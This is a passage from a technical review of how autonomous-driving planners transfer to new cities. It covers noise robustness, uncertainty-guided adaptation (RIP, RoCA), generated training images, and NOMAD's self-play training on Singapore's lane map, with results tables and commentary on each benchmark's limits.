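All five planners scored lowest when they faced noise in new places. Canevaro and colleagues write that noise compounds the difficulty of new places, with planners that already struggle losing still more, but at the strongest noise level all five lost less to noise at the new sites than on nuPlan's scenarios, both in points and as percentages. PlanTF lost 49% of its score to strong correlated noise on nuPlan's scenarios and 32% at the new sites. Had it lost 49% at the new sites too, it would have scored 17 points there instead of 23. Under the weakest independent noise, two planners lost slightly more points at the new sites than on nuPlan's scenarios (1.9 against 0.6 for CaRL, and 2.1 against 1.3 for PlanTF).

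The losses under strong noise are smaller partly because a scenario in which the car stood still already scored zero, and noise in the controls couldn't lower it. Many of the new scenarios also involve slow driving, where a steering error moves the car less far sideways.

The loosened thresholds probably matter as well. In nuPlan's scenarios, which kept the default limits, a car that noise pushed half a metre off the road scored zero. At the new sites, the same car could go almost 3 metres off the road without that penalty, and it could brake harder before losing points for comfort. A fair test of whether unfamiliar places make planners more sensitive to control errors would apply the same thresholds everywhere and include only scenarios that the planner completed without noise. The published averages give little support to that idea, though they can't rule it out.

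### Harder situations in familiar cities

The drone sites differ from nuPlan's cities in both place and situation. The interPlan benchmark, from *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, changes only the situation. It builds 80 scenarios from recordings in nuPlan's four cities by adding roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles or pedestrians who step out as the car approaches. In 30 of them, the route requires a lane change, sometimes in front of drivers who don't make room. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero.

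PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42 on this benchmark, a larger drop than at the drone sites, and the learned planners in the original study scored between 4 and 25. Le Large and colleagues report a score of 25 for Diffusion Planner, which scores 82 in nuPlan's normal reactive simulation. Unfamiliar situations on familiar streets can therefore lower a planner's score more than a new city does. Much of the drop in Munich and Sindelfingen may come from crowds and parking manoeuvres that would have been just as difficult in Boston.

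interPlan has weaknesses of its own. PDM-Closed scored about 62 in the lane-change scenarios without ever changing lanes, because it kept its points for safe and comfortable driving. The human's recorded path can't help to calibrate the thresholds, since the original driver never met the added obstacles, and it scores only 15. A larger version with 335 scenarios also exists, and its scores are not comparable with those from the 80. Diffusion Planner scores 53 on the larger set, where Flow Planner, from *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), scores 62.

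Newer planners have improved on these results without any additional driving data. Mosaic runs both PDM-Closed and a learned planner called FlowDrive\*. At each step it rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, follows the better remaining path, and brakes hard if none remain. It scores 54 on the 80 interPlan scenarios, against 44 for FlowDrive\* and 41 for PDM-Closed. On the ten accident scenes, where each planner alone scored zero, the combination scored 30, so the two evidently fail at different moments. Le Large and colleagues did not test Mosaic on the drone recordings.

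Yu and colleagues did test their planner, G2DP, there, after training it only on nuPlan data. Like Diffusion Planner, G2DP creates a path from random noise, but it also uses a second network to predict which parts of the road will be occupied over the next three seconds. In the last steps of the calculation, it pushes the path away from those areas and along the route. G2DP avoided at-fault collisions in 81% of the 411 drone scenarios, compared with 70% for Diffusion Planner, and made enough progress in 75%, compared with 64%. It still left the drivable area in almost a third of the scenarios and covered only about half of the human driver's distance.

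## Adapting with a small amount of target data: the RoCA experiments

The planners in Shift & Drift had no training at the sites where they were tested. A company moving into a new city can usually record some local driving first, and it wants to collect and label as little as possible. It could estimate how unfamiliar each situation is to the policy and collect demonstrations only where the estimate is high. A car could also use the estimate to decide when to drive more cautiously or hand control to a person.

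### Disagreement among networks

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tried both uses. They trained several networks, each on a different random sample of the same demonstrations. Given an observation x, network k assigns each possible path y a density q_k(y | x), which is high if the expert would probably take that path. Networks that agree in familiar scenes may differ in unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their values can serve as a signal of novelty:

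u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), also uses the networks to choose a path. Its most cautious version takes the path whose lowest score is highest:

y\* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

Suppose three networks give path A log-densities of −1, −1 and −10, and path B −5, −6 and −5. Path A has the better average (−4 against −5.3), but the cautious rule chooses B because its worst score is −6, against −10 for A. The variance is 18 for A and 0.2 for B. A planner with only one network might well have chosen A, since two of the three networks favour it.

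Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL to test the method in closed loop. It is a set of CARLA scenes with road shapes that don't occur in Town01, where all the policies had trained on recordings of CARLA's autopilot. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-command policy | 66 | 60 | 20 |
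| One network scoring paths | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| RIP, average score | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| RIP, worst score | 87 | 88 | 42 |

The single-network method had already solved CARLA's standard tasks almost perfectly when trained in Town01 and tested in Town02, so Town02 was an easy test of transfer. RIP doubled the single-network method's success rate in roundabouts but still failed in more than half of the runs. RIP's lead on unusual turns is uncertain because its standard error there is 14 points.

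The researchers also collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and checked the signal four seconds before each crash. The variance across networks was a useful warning, but the single network's density was not.

AdaRIP, the adaptive version, requests a path from the expert whenever the variance exceeds a threshold. The car follows that path, and the networks train on it immediately. This resembles DAgger, except that the expert labels only high-variance situations. Success on the hardest CARNOVEL scenes rose with the number of expert demonstrations. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that such updates can erase earlier skills and use data inefficiently. Their expert was also the autopilot, which can respond at once, unlike a person who has to take over a moving car.

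### Predicting a path and its uncertainty

Running several networks in a car takes a lot of computation, so *RoCA* adds a Gaussian process to a single planner instead. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the values at stored points, giving more weight to similar points, and calculates a variance for each prediction.

The base planner turns camera images into tokens, which are lists of numbers. One token describes the car itself and others describe nearby vehicles. RoCA learns a library of 112 groups with 64 basis tokens each, and pairs every basis token with a path. Of these groups, 48 are for the car itself, 16 for each of the commands "left", "right" and "straight", and 64 are for other vehicles. RoCA assigns a new token x to a group c, then calculates the path and its variance:

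p̂ = w_c + κ(x, B_c) κ(B_c)⁻¹ W_c

σ² = κ(x) − κ(x, B_c) κ(B_c)⁻¹ κ(x, B_c)ᵀ + σ²_noise

Here w_c is the group's typical path, B_c holds the group's basis tokens, and W_c holds the differences between those tokens' paths and the typical one. The function κ measures how similar two tokens are. In the simplest case, it is 1 for identical tokens and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

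Suppose a token has a similarity of 0.8 to one basis token and 0 to the rest, and the basis tokens have no similarity to one another. If the matching basis token's path ends 1 metre to the left of the group's typical path, the predicted path ends 0.8 metres to the left, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 plus noise. If the similarity is only 0.1, the predicted path ends 0.1 metres to the left, with a variance of 0.99 plus noise. So in an unfamiliar scene, the prediction is close to the group's typical path and the variance is close to its maximum.

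The variance depends only on how close the token is to the stored ones. If the planner turns an empty road in Singapore into almost the same token as an empty road in Boston, the variance will be low even though the predicted path may be on the wrong side of the road. A signal like this can detect a change in what the planner receives, but not a change in how it should respond.

Training in the source city has three stages:

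1. The base planner trains normally for 48 passes through the data.
2. Its weights stay fixed for six passes while RoCA learns the basis tokens and the Gaussian process.
3. The planner trains for another 20 passes, with an added penalty for departing from the Gaussian process's predictions. Scenes with a high variance count for more.

The penalty is a form of regularisation, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting its training data in fragile ways. A slight change in a token, caused for example by different lighting, can sharply change an ordinary planner's path, but the Gaussian process gives similar tokens similar paths. Engineers can remove the Gaussian process after training, and the planner then runs as fast as before. Keeping it to predict the path gives better results but raises the time per plan from 133 to 167 milliseconds for SparseDrive, one of the two camera-based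 planners tested.

The planner trains for another ten passes over the target city's data. If the human driver's paths are available, they serve as training targets alongside the Gaussian process. Otherwise, it learns from the Gaussian process alone and needs only images.

### Boston to Singapore with and without adaptation

The table gives position errors and collision rates for planners trained on nuScenes scenes from Boston and tested open-loop on scenes from Singapore. VAD is the other camera-based planner.

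| Version | Data from Singapore | VAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base planner | None | 1.25 m, 0.43% | 0.90 m, 0.17% |
| RoCA in source training | None | 1.18 m, 0.21% | 0.79 m, 0.15% |
| RoCA, adapted | Images | 1.03 m, 0.19% | 0.71 m, 0.13% |
| Base planner, fine-tuned | Images and drivers' paths | 1.19 m, 0.26% | 0.54 m, 0.11% |
| RoCA, adapted | Images and drivers' paths | 0.95 m, 0.18% | 0.49 m, 0.10% |

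RoCA halved VAD's collision rate without training on any Singapore data, but the position errors are better evidence because the collision counts are small. Singapore has 73 test scenes, or roughly 2,900 samples, so the improvement amounts to about six collisions for VAD and less than one for SparseDrive.

The RoCA experiments don't clearly show that the regularisation helps transfer in particular, rather than planning in general. It cut VAD's error by 16% when the model was trained and tested on both cities, compared with 5% in the move to Singapore. SparseDrive improved more in the move, with a 13% cut compared with 3% on both cities. Where the car had to turn, which makes continuing the current motion a poor guess, the errors in Singapore fell by 24% for VAD and 11% for SparseDrive.

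For VAD, adapting from images alone worked better than ordinary fine-tuning with the drivers' paths, but for SparseDrive the fine-tuning worked better. The Singapore-to-Boston results follow a similar pattern but are less reliable. The paper gives identical figures for all Boston test scenes and for the turning scenes alone, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

Most nuScenes test drives follow the same streets as the training drives, so a planner that adapts on Singapore's training drives may also have an advantage from memorising the streets it is tested on. If it does, some of the gain from adaptation would disappear on other streets in the same city.

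### Choosing which samples to label

RoCA can also choose the target samples with the highest variance. nuScenes has 12,435 training samples from Singapore, recorded at two per second, so 5% of them correspond to about five minutes of driving and 15% to about 16 minutes. The table gives SparseDrive's position errors in Singapore, in metres, after adaptation with the drivers' paths.

| Share of samples used | Fine-tuned, random choice | Fine-tuned, highest variance | RoCA, random choice | RoCA, highest variance |
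|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

With 15% of the samples, chosen by variance, RoCA nearly matched the 0.54-metre error that ordinary fine-tuning reached with all of them. Most of the gain came from the way RoCA adapts the planner. At 15%, switching from fine-tuning to RoCA cut the error by 0.19 metres, and choosing samples by variance cut it by another 0.07. According to the ICML 2026 slides for *RoCA*, choosing samples by RoCA's variance also worked better than choosing them by the disagreement of several networks, the kind of signal RIP uses.

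RoCA mostly saves the work of processing and labelling, and needs about as much driving as before. A company must still record the whole set and run the planner on it to find the samples with the highest variance. Five minutes of moments picked from across a city are also more varied than one five-minute drive, so a short recording may not work as well. Adapting on images alone, from all of the Singapore training drives, reduced the error to 0.71 metres, the same as adapting on a random 5% with the drivers' paths.

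### From simulation to real recordings

The slides also report transfer from Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark, to real nuScenes recordings. The base planner, ORION, is built around a vision-language model. Without training on nuScenes, its position error was 0.98 metres, and RoCA reduced it to 0.68. After adaptation on nuScenes, the error was 0.44 metres when the adaptation used the drivers' paths and 0.52 when it did not.

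The planner trained only in a simulator had an error of 0.68 metres, a modest result on this test. *RoCA* lists an error of 0.66 metres for Zhai and colleagues' small network, which receives no images and was trained on nuScenes. If the two figures use the same scoring, the simulator-trained planner did no better than a network that extends the car's recent motion. Only the adapted versions of the planner had clearly lower errors than that network.

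The same slides show ORION's closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive rising from 77.7 to 80.4, but that benchmark doesn't test transfer. All the RoCA transfer results are open-loop, so they don't show whether an adapted car would recover from its own errors in the new city.

Weighting each error by the policy's uncertainty may make open-loop tests more informative. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), scores weighted this way had a 13% higher correlation with closed-loop driving in CARLA.

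### Does a novelty signal work in a new city?

A signal that guides adaptation has to work in places the policy was never trained on. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Past* with the Shifts dataset, whose test recordings include two cities missing from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, and unfamiliar weather such as snow. The networks in the study predict how vehicles will move but do not drive. The researchers measured how often a signal is higher for a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene than for a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

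Signals based on RIP scored between 51% and 53%, barely better than chance. A new signal reached 71%. It uses a small added network that predicts the later half of a vehicle's observed path from the earlier half, and it measures the size of the correction that training would then make at the network's last layer. The prediction error alone scored 51%, so the correction contains information that the error does not.

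These results don't necessarily contradict the CARNOVEL tests, where the variance gave useful warnings, because the two studies measured different things. Filos and colleagues checked whether the variance was high before crashes, while De Vita and colleagues checked whether it was high in unfamiliar cities and weather. A straight, empty road in Tel Aviv is unfamiliar but easy, so a signal that responds to difficulty should stay low there and would score badly on the Shifts test.

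Evidence from another kind of policy supports this reading. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), policies learned by driving among copies of themselves, some of which were rewarded for creating situations that raised their neighbours' uncertainty. Failures were 14.8 times as frequent at high uncertainty as at low. Compared with ordinary self-play, this training raised scores from 98.0% to 99.1% on nuPlan and from 78.0% to 82.4% on Argoverse 2, with no training on either dataset. For choosing demonstrations, a signal of difficulty may be more useful than one that only detects a new place.

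The variety of the training data also affects such signals, including Jaiswal's surprise score for traffic scenes. Jaiswal's model receives the positions and movements of the car and its 20 nearest neighbours. From the first 30 of 50 time steps, it predicts its own internal description of the last 20, and the score is the average squared error of that prediction:

s = ‖z_pred − z_target‖² / 512

A model trained on nuPlan and Argoverse 2 together showed lower surprise on Miami and Austin than one trained on the same amount of data from nuPlan alone, and Jaiswal concludes that geographic diversity matters more than data volume. Training on all 263,000 scenarios from both datasets gave a score of 0.236, no better than the 0.228 from the mixed set of 63,000.

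The comparison only roughly contrasts one city with several, since nuPlan already covers four cities, and Miami and Austin were unseen only for the nuPlan model. The larger run on Argoverse 2 alone became unstable during training and used a single seed, so it is weak evidence about the effect of data volume.

A useful novelty detector would give low scores to ordinary scenes in a new city and high scores to scenes the car is likely to handle badly. Low average surprise doesn't show that a score can do this. Jaiswal did not test whether the score separates the two kinds of scene, and no car drove in the experiment. Each model measures surprise against its own internal description, so a score of 0.2 may mean different things in different models.

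### Adapting from unlabelled video

Another approach adapts the planner during testing, so it needs no target recordings in advance. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) did this open-loop with a SparseDrive planner trained only on Boston data, where its position error was 0.61 metres.

| Singapore district | Error before | Error after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
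|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Adaptation removed 10% to 36% of the extra error compared with Boston. The original planner's collision rate was five times as high in Holland Village as in Queenstown, so a single figure for Singapore doesn't show the large differences within the city.

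*CityGen* instead turns recordings from the source city, Singapore, into training images that resemble the target city, Boston. Its target data is unlabelled video from Boston. A vision-language model describes the look of Boston's streets, and an image generator combines these descriptions with Singapore's lane lines and vehicle positions, so the Singapore labels still apply to the new images. The planner, UniAD, was trained on these images and then on real Singapore recordings.

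In the open-loop test in Boston, the generated images reduced the position error from 1.045 to 0.984 metres. A planner trained on both cities had an error of 0.871 metres, so the images closed about a third of the gap. The collision rate fell from 0.442% to 0.350%, but ordinary image enhancement alone achieved 0.353%. The planner trained on both cities had a higher rate of 0.373%, so differences this small probably mean little.

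The Boston descriptions mattered. With images generated from Singapore descriptions instead, the position error rose to 1.169 metres, worse than with no generated images. But since the lanes and vehicles come from Singapore, the generated streets should still show traffic on the left. The method can prepare a planner for Boston's appearance but can't teach it which side of the road to use, which may be one reason the gain in planning was modest.

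### One pass of fine-tuning at a new intersection

In *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a model that imitates human drivers, so that engineers can test automated cars alongside simulated human drivers. They trained it on recorded driving from one American intersection, then adapted it to another with a single pass through that intersection's training data.

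The distributions of five measurements in simulated and real driving were compared using a distance that is 0 when the simulated and real distributions match. Time to collision and closing speed describe two vehicles before and after one of them adjusts its speed.

| Measurement | Original intersection only | After one pass at the new one | Fully trained at the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, before | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
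| Closing speed, before | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Duration of the adjustment | 0.313 | 0.298 | 0.254 |
| Time to collision, after | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| Closing speed, after | 0.124 | 0.052 | 0.028 |

The last column is a native reference, which the RoCA tests lack. One pass closed about three quarters of the gap to full training for two of the measurements, but only about a quarter for the duration of the adjustment and the final time to collision.

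Unlike the RoCA and CityGen tests, this one was closed-loop, meaning each simulated movement determined the driver's next position and view. But the score measures resemblance to human drivers, including risky ones, so it is weak evidence of whether a car controlled this way would be safe. A single pass limits the amount of training, but it may use every recording from the new intersection. The result is therefore evidence that adaptation can be quick, but not that it needs few demonstrations.

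## Adapting with a map and no target demonstrations: the NOMAD experiments

RoCA and the other adaptation methods in the previous section needed recordings from the new city, even if only unlabelled video. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tested whether a map of the city's lanes, which is cheaper to obtain, could replace the recordings. Their method, NOMAD, places many copies of a policy cloned from Boston drivers in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map and trains them by trial and error as they drive among one another.

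The Boston policy reached its goal in Singapore 42% of the time before this practice and 87% to 94% of the time afterwards, depending on which saved version the researchers tested. The change of city explains only part of that improvement, because even a policy cloned from Singapore drivers reached its goal 55% of the time.

### Practice traffic from a map

Wang and colleagues took 4,000 nine-second scenes from each city in nuPlan, the dataset from the planner comparison, using 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. They cloned a policy from the Boston training scenes. It receives its own speed and goal, the exact positions of up to 63 nearby vehicles, and up to 200 nearby pieces of road. Ten times a second, it chooses how far to move forwards and sideways and how much to turn, picking each from 256 values.

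A simple program then fills Singapore's map with traffic. It chooses the number of vehicles from an estimate of the city's traffic density, places them along the lanes with safe gaps, and gives the moving ones speeds that average 85% of the local limit. Each moving vehicle gets a goal further along its lane or the lanes that follow, on average nine seconds away at its starting speed. The program made eight scenes for each of the 3,200 map segments, or 25,600 in total, without copying any recorded driver's path.

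NOMAD did use some information from Singapore recordings. Wang and colleagues estimated traffic density from the Singapore training scenes. They had no posted speed limits, so they used the highest starting speed recorded in each segment. A company could get the density from traffic sensors and the speed limits from road signs. Moderate errors in the density estimate barely changed the results, but large ones lowered the success rate.

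### The reward and the penalty

Copies of the policy drive all the moving vehicles in each generated scene. At every step, each vehicle receives the reward

r = 1.0 · G − 0.75 · C − 0.75 · O

where G is 1 if the vehicle has reached its goal, C is 1 if it has collided and O is 1 if it is off the road. A car that reaches its goal cleanly earns 1. If it cuts across the pavement for one step on the way, it earns 0.25, and if it does so for two steps, it ends up with −0.5 (ignoring a small discount on later rewards).

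The reward has no terms for speed limits, traffic lights or which side of the road to drive on. The policy can learn to keep left from the practice scenes, where vehicles start in lanes that run in the correct direction and have goals further along those lanes.

A policy trained on this reward alone might reach its goals in ways no person would drive. NOMAD therefore starts from the cloned policy's weights and subtracts a penalty for moving away from its behaviour:

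J(θ) = J_PPO(θ) − λ · E[(1/H) Σₜ D(π⁰(·|oₜ) ‖ π_θ(·|oₜ))]

Here J_PPO is the objective of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. The cloned Boston policy is π⁰, the policy in training is π_θ, H is the number of steps in a drive, and λ is 0.08. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

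D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Suppose the Boston policy moves right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. If the new policy swaps the two probabilities, D is 1.76. If it cuts the probability of moving right to 0.001, D is 5.9. So D becomes large when the new policy almost never does something the Boston drivers usually did. But the formula averages D over the whole drive, so the policy can depart sharply from Boston habits for a few moments without raising the average much.

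The researchers trained for a billion steps, which took 72 hours of computing on a data-centre graphics processor.

### Success and realism

The success rate is the probability that a vehicle comes within 2 metres of its goal before the nine seconds run out:

S = P(distance to goal ≤ 2 m at some step t ≤ 90)

A drive doesn't end when the car crashes or leaves the road, so a car that hits another and still reaches its goal counts as a success. This makes the measure more lenient than NoCrash's.

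Realism measures how well the policy's driving matches that of people in the same city. In principle, it is the expected log-probability that the policy assigns to the recorded human drives:

R = E[log q_π(human drive)]

In practice, Wang and colleagues used the score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for simulated road users. It covers nine features in three groups. One group describes motion (speed, acceleration and turning), another describes interaction with other road users, and the third describes position relative to the road edge. For each feature, the researchers run the policy several times, build a histogram of the values it produces, and look up the probability pₜ of the human's value at each step. The feature's score is

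m = exp[(1/H) Σₜ ln pₜ]

If pₜ is 0.5 for half of the steps and 0.1 for the other half, m is 0.22. The overall score is a weighted average in which collisions and road departures count double, so these two features make up 4/11 (36%) of the total weight.

Collisions and road departures are also the two things the reward penalizes. A policy can therefore raise its realism score by staying on the road, even if its movements become less human. During NOMAD's training, the score for road-edge features rose from about 0.55 to 0.87, while the score for motion fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

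### Results in Singapore

The table gives the results on the 800 Singapore test scenes.

| Policy | Success rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 4% | 0.41 |
| Constant speed and direction | 19% | 0.61 |
| Cloned in Boston, zero-shot | 42% | 0.68 |
| Cloned on 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human driving, rounded to the policy's actions | 88% | 0.81 |

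NOMAD has a range of results because the researchers saved many versions during training and kept the Pareto frontier, the versions that no other version beat on both success and realism. Along this frontier, a gain of 7 percentage points in success lowers realism by only about 0.01. Choosing versions by their test scores could have exaggerated the results, so Wang and colleagues retested the chosen versions on 800 new scenes, and the success rates hardly changed.

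NOMAD's 94% is higher than the 88% for human driving only because each recorded human movement was rounded to the nearest value the policy can choose. The small errors add up, and in some drives the car misses the 2-metre circle around its goal. Without rounding, the recorded drives score 100%.

### How much of the failure came from the move

The Boston policy's 57.7% failure rate overstates how badly it transferred. A native reference policy, cloned in the same way from Singapore drivers, failed 44.5% of the time on the same test scenes, only about 13 points less. The Boston policy also succeeded only 56% of the time in Boston, so it lost about 13 points when it moved to Singapore.

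The remaining failures probably come mostly from weak cloning. The training set holds 3,200 nine-second scenes, or eight hours of recorded traffic, and Wang and colleagues attribute the Singapore clone's modest score to the small amount of data. NOMAD raised the success rate by 45 to 52 points over the zero-shot policy, so roughly a quarter of its gain corresponds to the loss caused by the move. A Singapore clone would also have needed the rest of the improvement.

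A fairer native reference is a Singapore clone that also practises in Singapore. Wang and colleagues trained one on recorded and generated scenes, with the same reward and amount of practice as NOMAD, and found it only modestly better. Once both policies had practised in Singapore, it made little difference whether their demonstrations came from Boston or Singapore. The comparison can't show whether hundreds of hours of local demonstrations would have helped more.

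In the reverse direction, a Singapore clone succeeded 37% of the time in Boston, 19 points below the Boston clone. NOMAD raised this to between 72% and 89%, but the results varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points across the five runs for some saved versions. From Singapore to Pittsburgh, NOMAD reached 80% to 86%.

### Leaving the road, colliding and running out of time

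Wang and colleagues sorted the failures according to what had happened before the nine seconds ran out. The table shows percentages of all drives.

| Move | Policy | All failures | Left the road only | Collided only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston → Singapore | Zero-shot | 57.7 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 20.5 |
| Boston → Singapore | NOMAD | 7.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Singapore → Boston | Zero-shot | 63.3 | 18.8 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 33.3 |
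| Singapore → Boston | NOMAD | 13.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 9.7 |

In Singapore, failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of drives, which accounts for 70% of the improvement. Singapore's lanes are often narrower than Boston's, and in one example two cars driven by the Boston policy both left the road within 2.4 seconds. In Boston, the improvement came about equally from fewer cars leaving the road and fewer running out of time.

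In most of NOMAD's remaining failures, the car doesn't arrive in time. Some cars are too cautious near rows of parked cars, which were rare in the practice scenes because the map doesn't mark kerbside parking. A few start in car parks that aren't on the map and never get out.

### The wrong side of the road

In one Boston test scene, the zero-shot Singapore policy, which learned from drivers who keep left, controls four cars. One drifts into the oncoming lane and hits another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four cars have collided, two have left the road and none has reached its goal. When NOMAD drives the same cars from the same starting positions, they all keep right and reach their goals without colliding.

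Driving on the opposite side of the road explains little of the overall drop in success rate. Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that its traffic kept right, then ran the Boston policy on it. The policy's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. The Singapore policy gained a similar amount on a mirrored map of Boston, from 36.7% to 38.2%. Lane widths, junction layouts and traffic density must account for most of the remaining gap.

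This weakens the suggestion that camera-based planners did so badly when moved from Boston to Singapore because traffic there drives on the other side of the road, although a policy that reads a map may handle that change differently from one that reads images. NOMAD also made gains of a similar size between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both drive on the right.

### Training without the cloned policy or the local map

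The researchers also trained a policy from scratch on Singapore's map, using the same reward but no cloned policy. It succeeded about 99% of the time, more often than NOMAD, but its realism levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. Its best version still beat the zero-shot policy on both success and realism, so practice on the local map helped even without learning from human drivers. Starting from the Boston clone and staying close to it mainly made the driving more human. Raising λ in NOMAD made the driving more realistic but lowered the success rate.

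One experiment tested whether the local map was needed by giving the Boston clone the same amount of practice in Boston instead. It then did better in Singapore than the plain clone, but its success rate levelled off far below NOMAD's. So practice on Singapore's streets helped much more than the same amount of practice in Boston. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the Boston practice used recorded scenes while NOMAD used generated ones.

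Every Singapore scene in nuPlan comes from one district, One-North, so NOMAD trained its policy on the same road network it was tested on. Wang and colleagues argue that this matches real use, since a company would have the map of the area it plans to serve. But the result doesn't show how the adapted policy would drive in a Singapore district missing from its map, because it may have learned One-North's junctions rather than Singapore's streets in general.

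### Overfitting to the other drivers

In the main evaluation, the tested policy drives every moving vehicle in the scene, so each car meets only cars that behave the same way. If the policy has learned to let the car on the left go first, these cars won't crash into each other, but one might collide with a human driver who expects the opposite.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained policies without any human data for 100 billion steps of self-play, in which copies of a policy practice with one another. They tested the policies on 1,000 recorded scenes chosen for their many interactions, with the policy controlling one car at a time and different models controlling the rest of the traffic.

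| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained in the same way | 0.5% | 97% |
| IDM, the car-following formula | 4.0% | 80% |
| SMART, learned from recorded traffic | 4.6% | 82% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 64% |

Longer training didn't help. Throughout the 100 billion steps, the collision rate stayed near zero among copies and about ten times as high among IDM cars. Some collisions with replayed cars are hard to avoid, but PDM-Closed caused a collision in only 3.1% of the same scenes. It did so partly by driving so cautiously that it reached its goal only 21% of the time.

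In one of two tests with other traffic, NOMAD drove a single car while the rest replayed their recorded movements. Its success rate fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the loss of shared habits, but it still beat the zero-shot policy by a wide margin in all three moves. In this test too, a car that hit a replayed vehicle and then reached its goal counted as a success, so the result is better evidence that NOMAD can reach its goal than that it drives safely.

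The other test paired policies from five training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Success rates were almost identical to those of a policy paired with itself. For one saved version, both were 94.3%. The policies' success therefore did not depend on habits peculiar to a single run. The test is weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar traffic, because all five began as the same Boston clone and practised with the same reward and penalty.

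The penalty may protect NOMAD against the problem Distelzweig and colleagues found, since their policies had no human behaviour to stay close to. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested the same kind of penalty in scenes from Waymo's recordings in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). Their self-play policies drove one car among replayed human traffic in 10,000 unseen scenes.

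| Human data behind the penalty | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but ten minutes raised total collisions. A planner trained mainly by imitation on the entire dataset, about 52 days of driving, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%.

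Even without the penalty, Cornelisse and colleagues' collision rate of 2.1% is far below the 21.2% that Distelzweig and colleagues found. Some of the difference arises because the higher figure comes from deliberately difficult scenes, but Distelzweig and colleagues' policy still caused collisions 9.5% of the time on randomly chosen scenes. Both groups used the same simulator and Waymo's recordings, so training details, such as the size of the collision penalty, probably matter a great deal.

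NOMAD's penalty should therefore make the policy overfit less to copies of itself, but it also pulls the policy towards driving like people in Boston. Cornelisse and colleagues took their human data and test traffic from the same dataset. Nobody has tested whether a penalty based on one country's drivers protects a car as well in another country's traffic.

Another approach is to keep training a policy on the situations where it fails. *CounterPlay* (2026) takes a policy already trained for 100 billion steps of self-play, goes back to moments before its failures and trains it to drive differently from there. After another billion steps, the policy beat the original with all eight kinds of surrounding traffic in Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark. Policies given the same amount of extra training with other methods stayed within half a point of the original on the difficult scenes.

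### Short drives and perfect perception

Each test scene lasts nine seconds, and the median scene has only three vehicles. The generated practice scenes held about as many vehicles, but the median distance to the nearest one was 124 metres, compared with 27 metres in the test scenes. A classifier could tell generated scenes from recorded ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that they didn't tailor the practice to the test. The wide spacing also gave NOMAD little practice close to other cars, so its low collision figures don't show how it would handle a crowded junction.

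The policy also receives exact positions, so the experiment leaves out perception errors. The simulator carries out the chosen movements directly, without modelling tyres, steering or braking. The available actions include moving 2 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, which no car could do.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that such details matter when a policy is tested outside its training simulator. They trained policies by self-play, without human data, on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. When they tested the policies in CARLA, which has more realistic vehicle physics, the cars made no meaningful progress unless they had randomly varied during training how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration. Even with that variation, the policies scored 29 and 30 on CARLA's standard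 test routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW, which was trained on CARLA's own maps.

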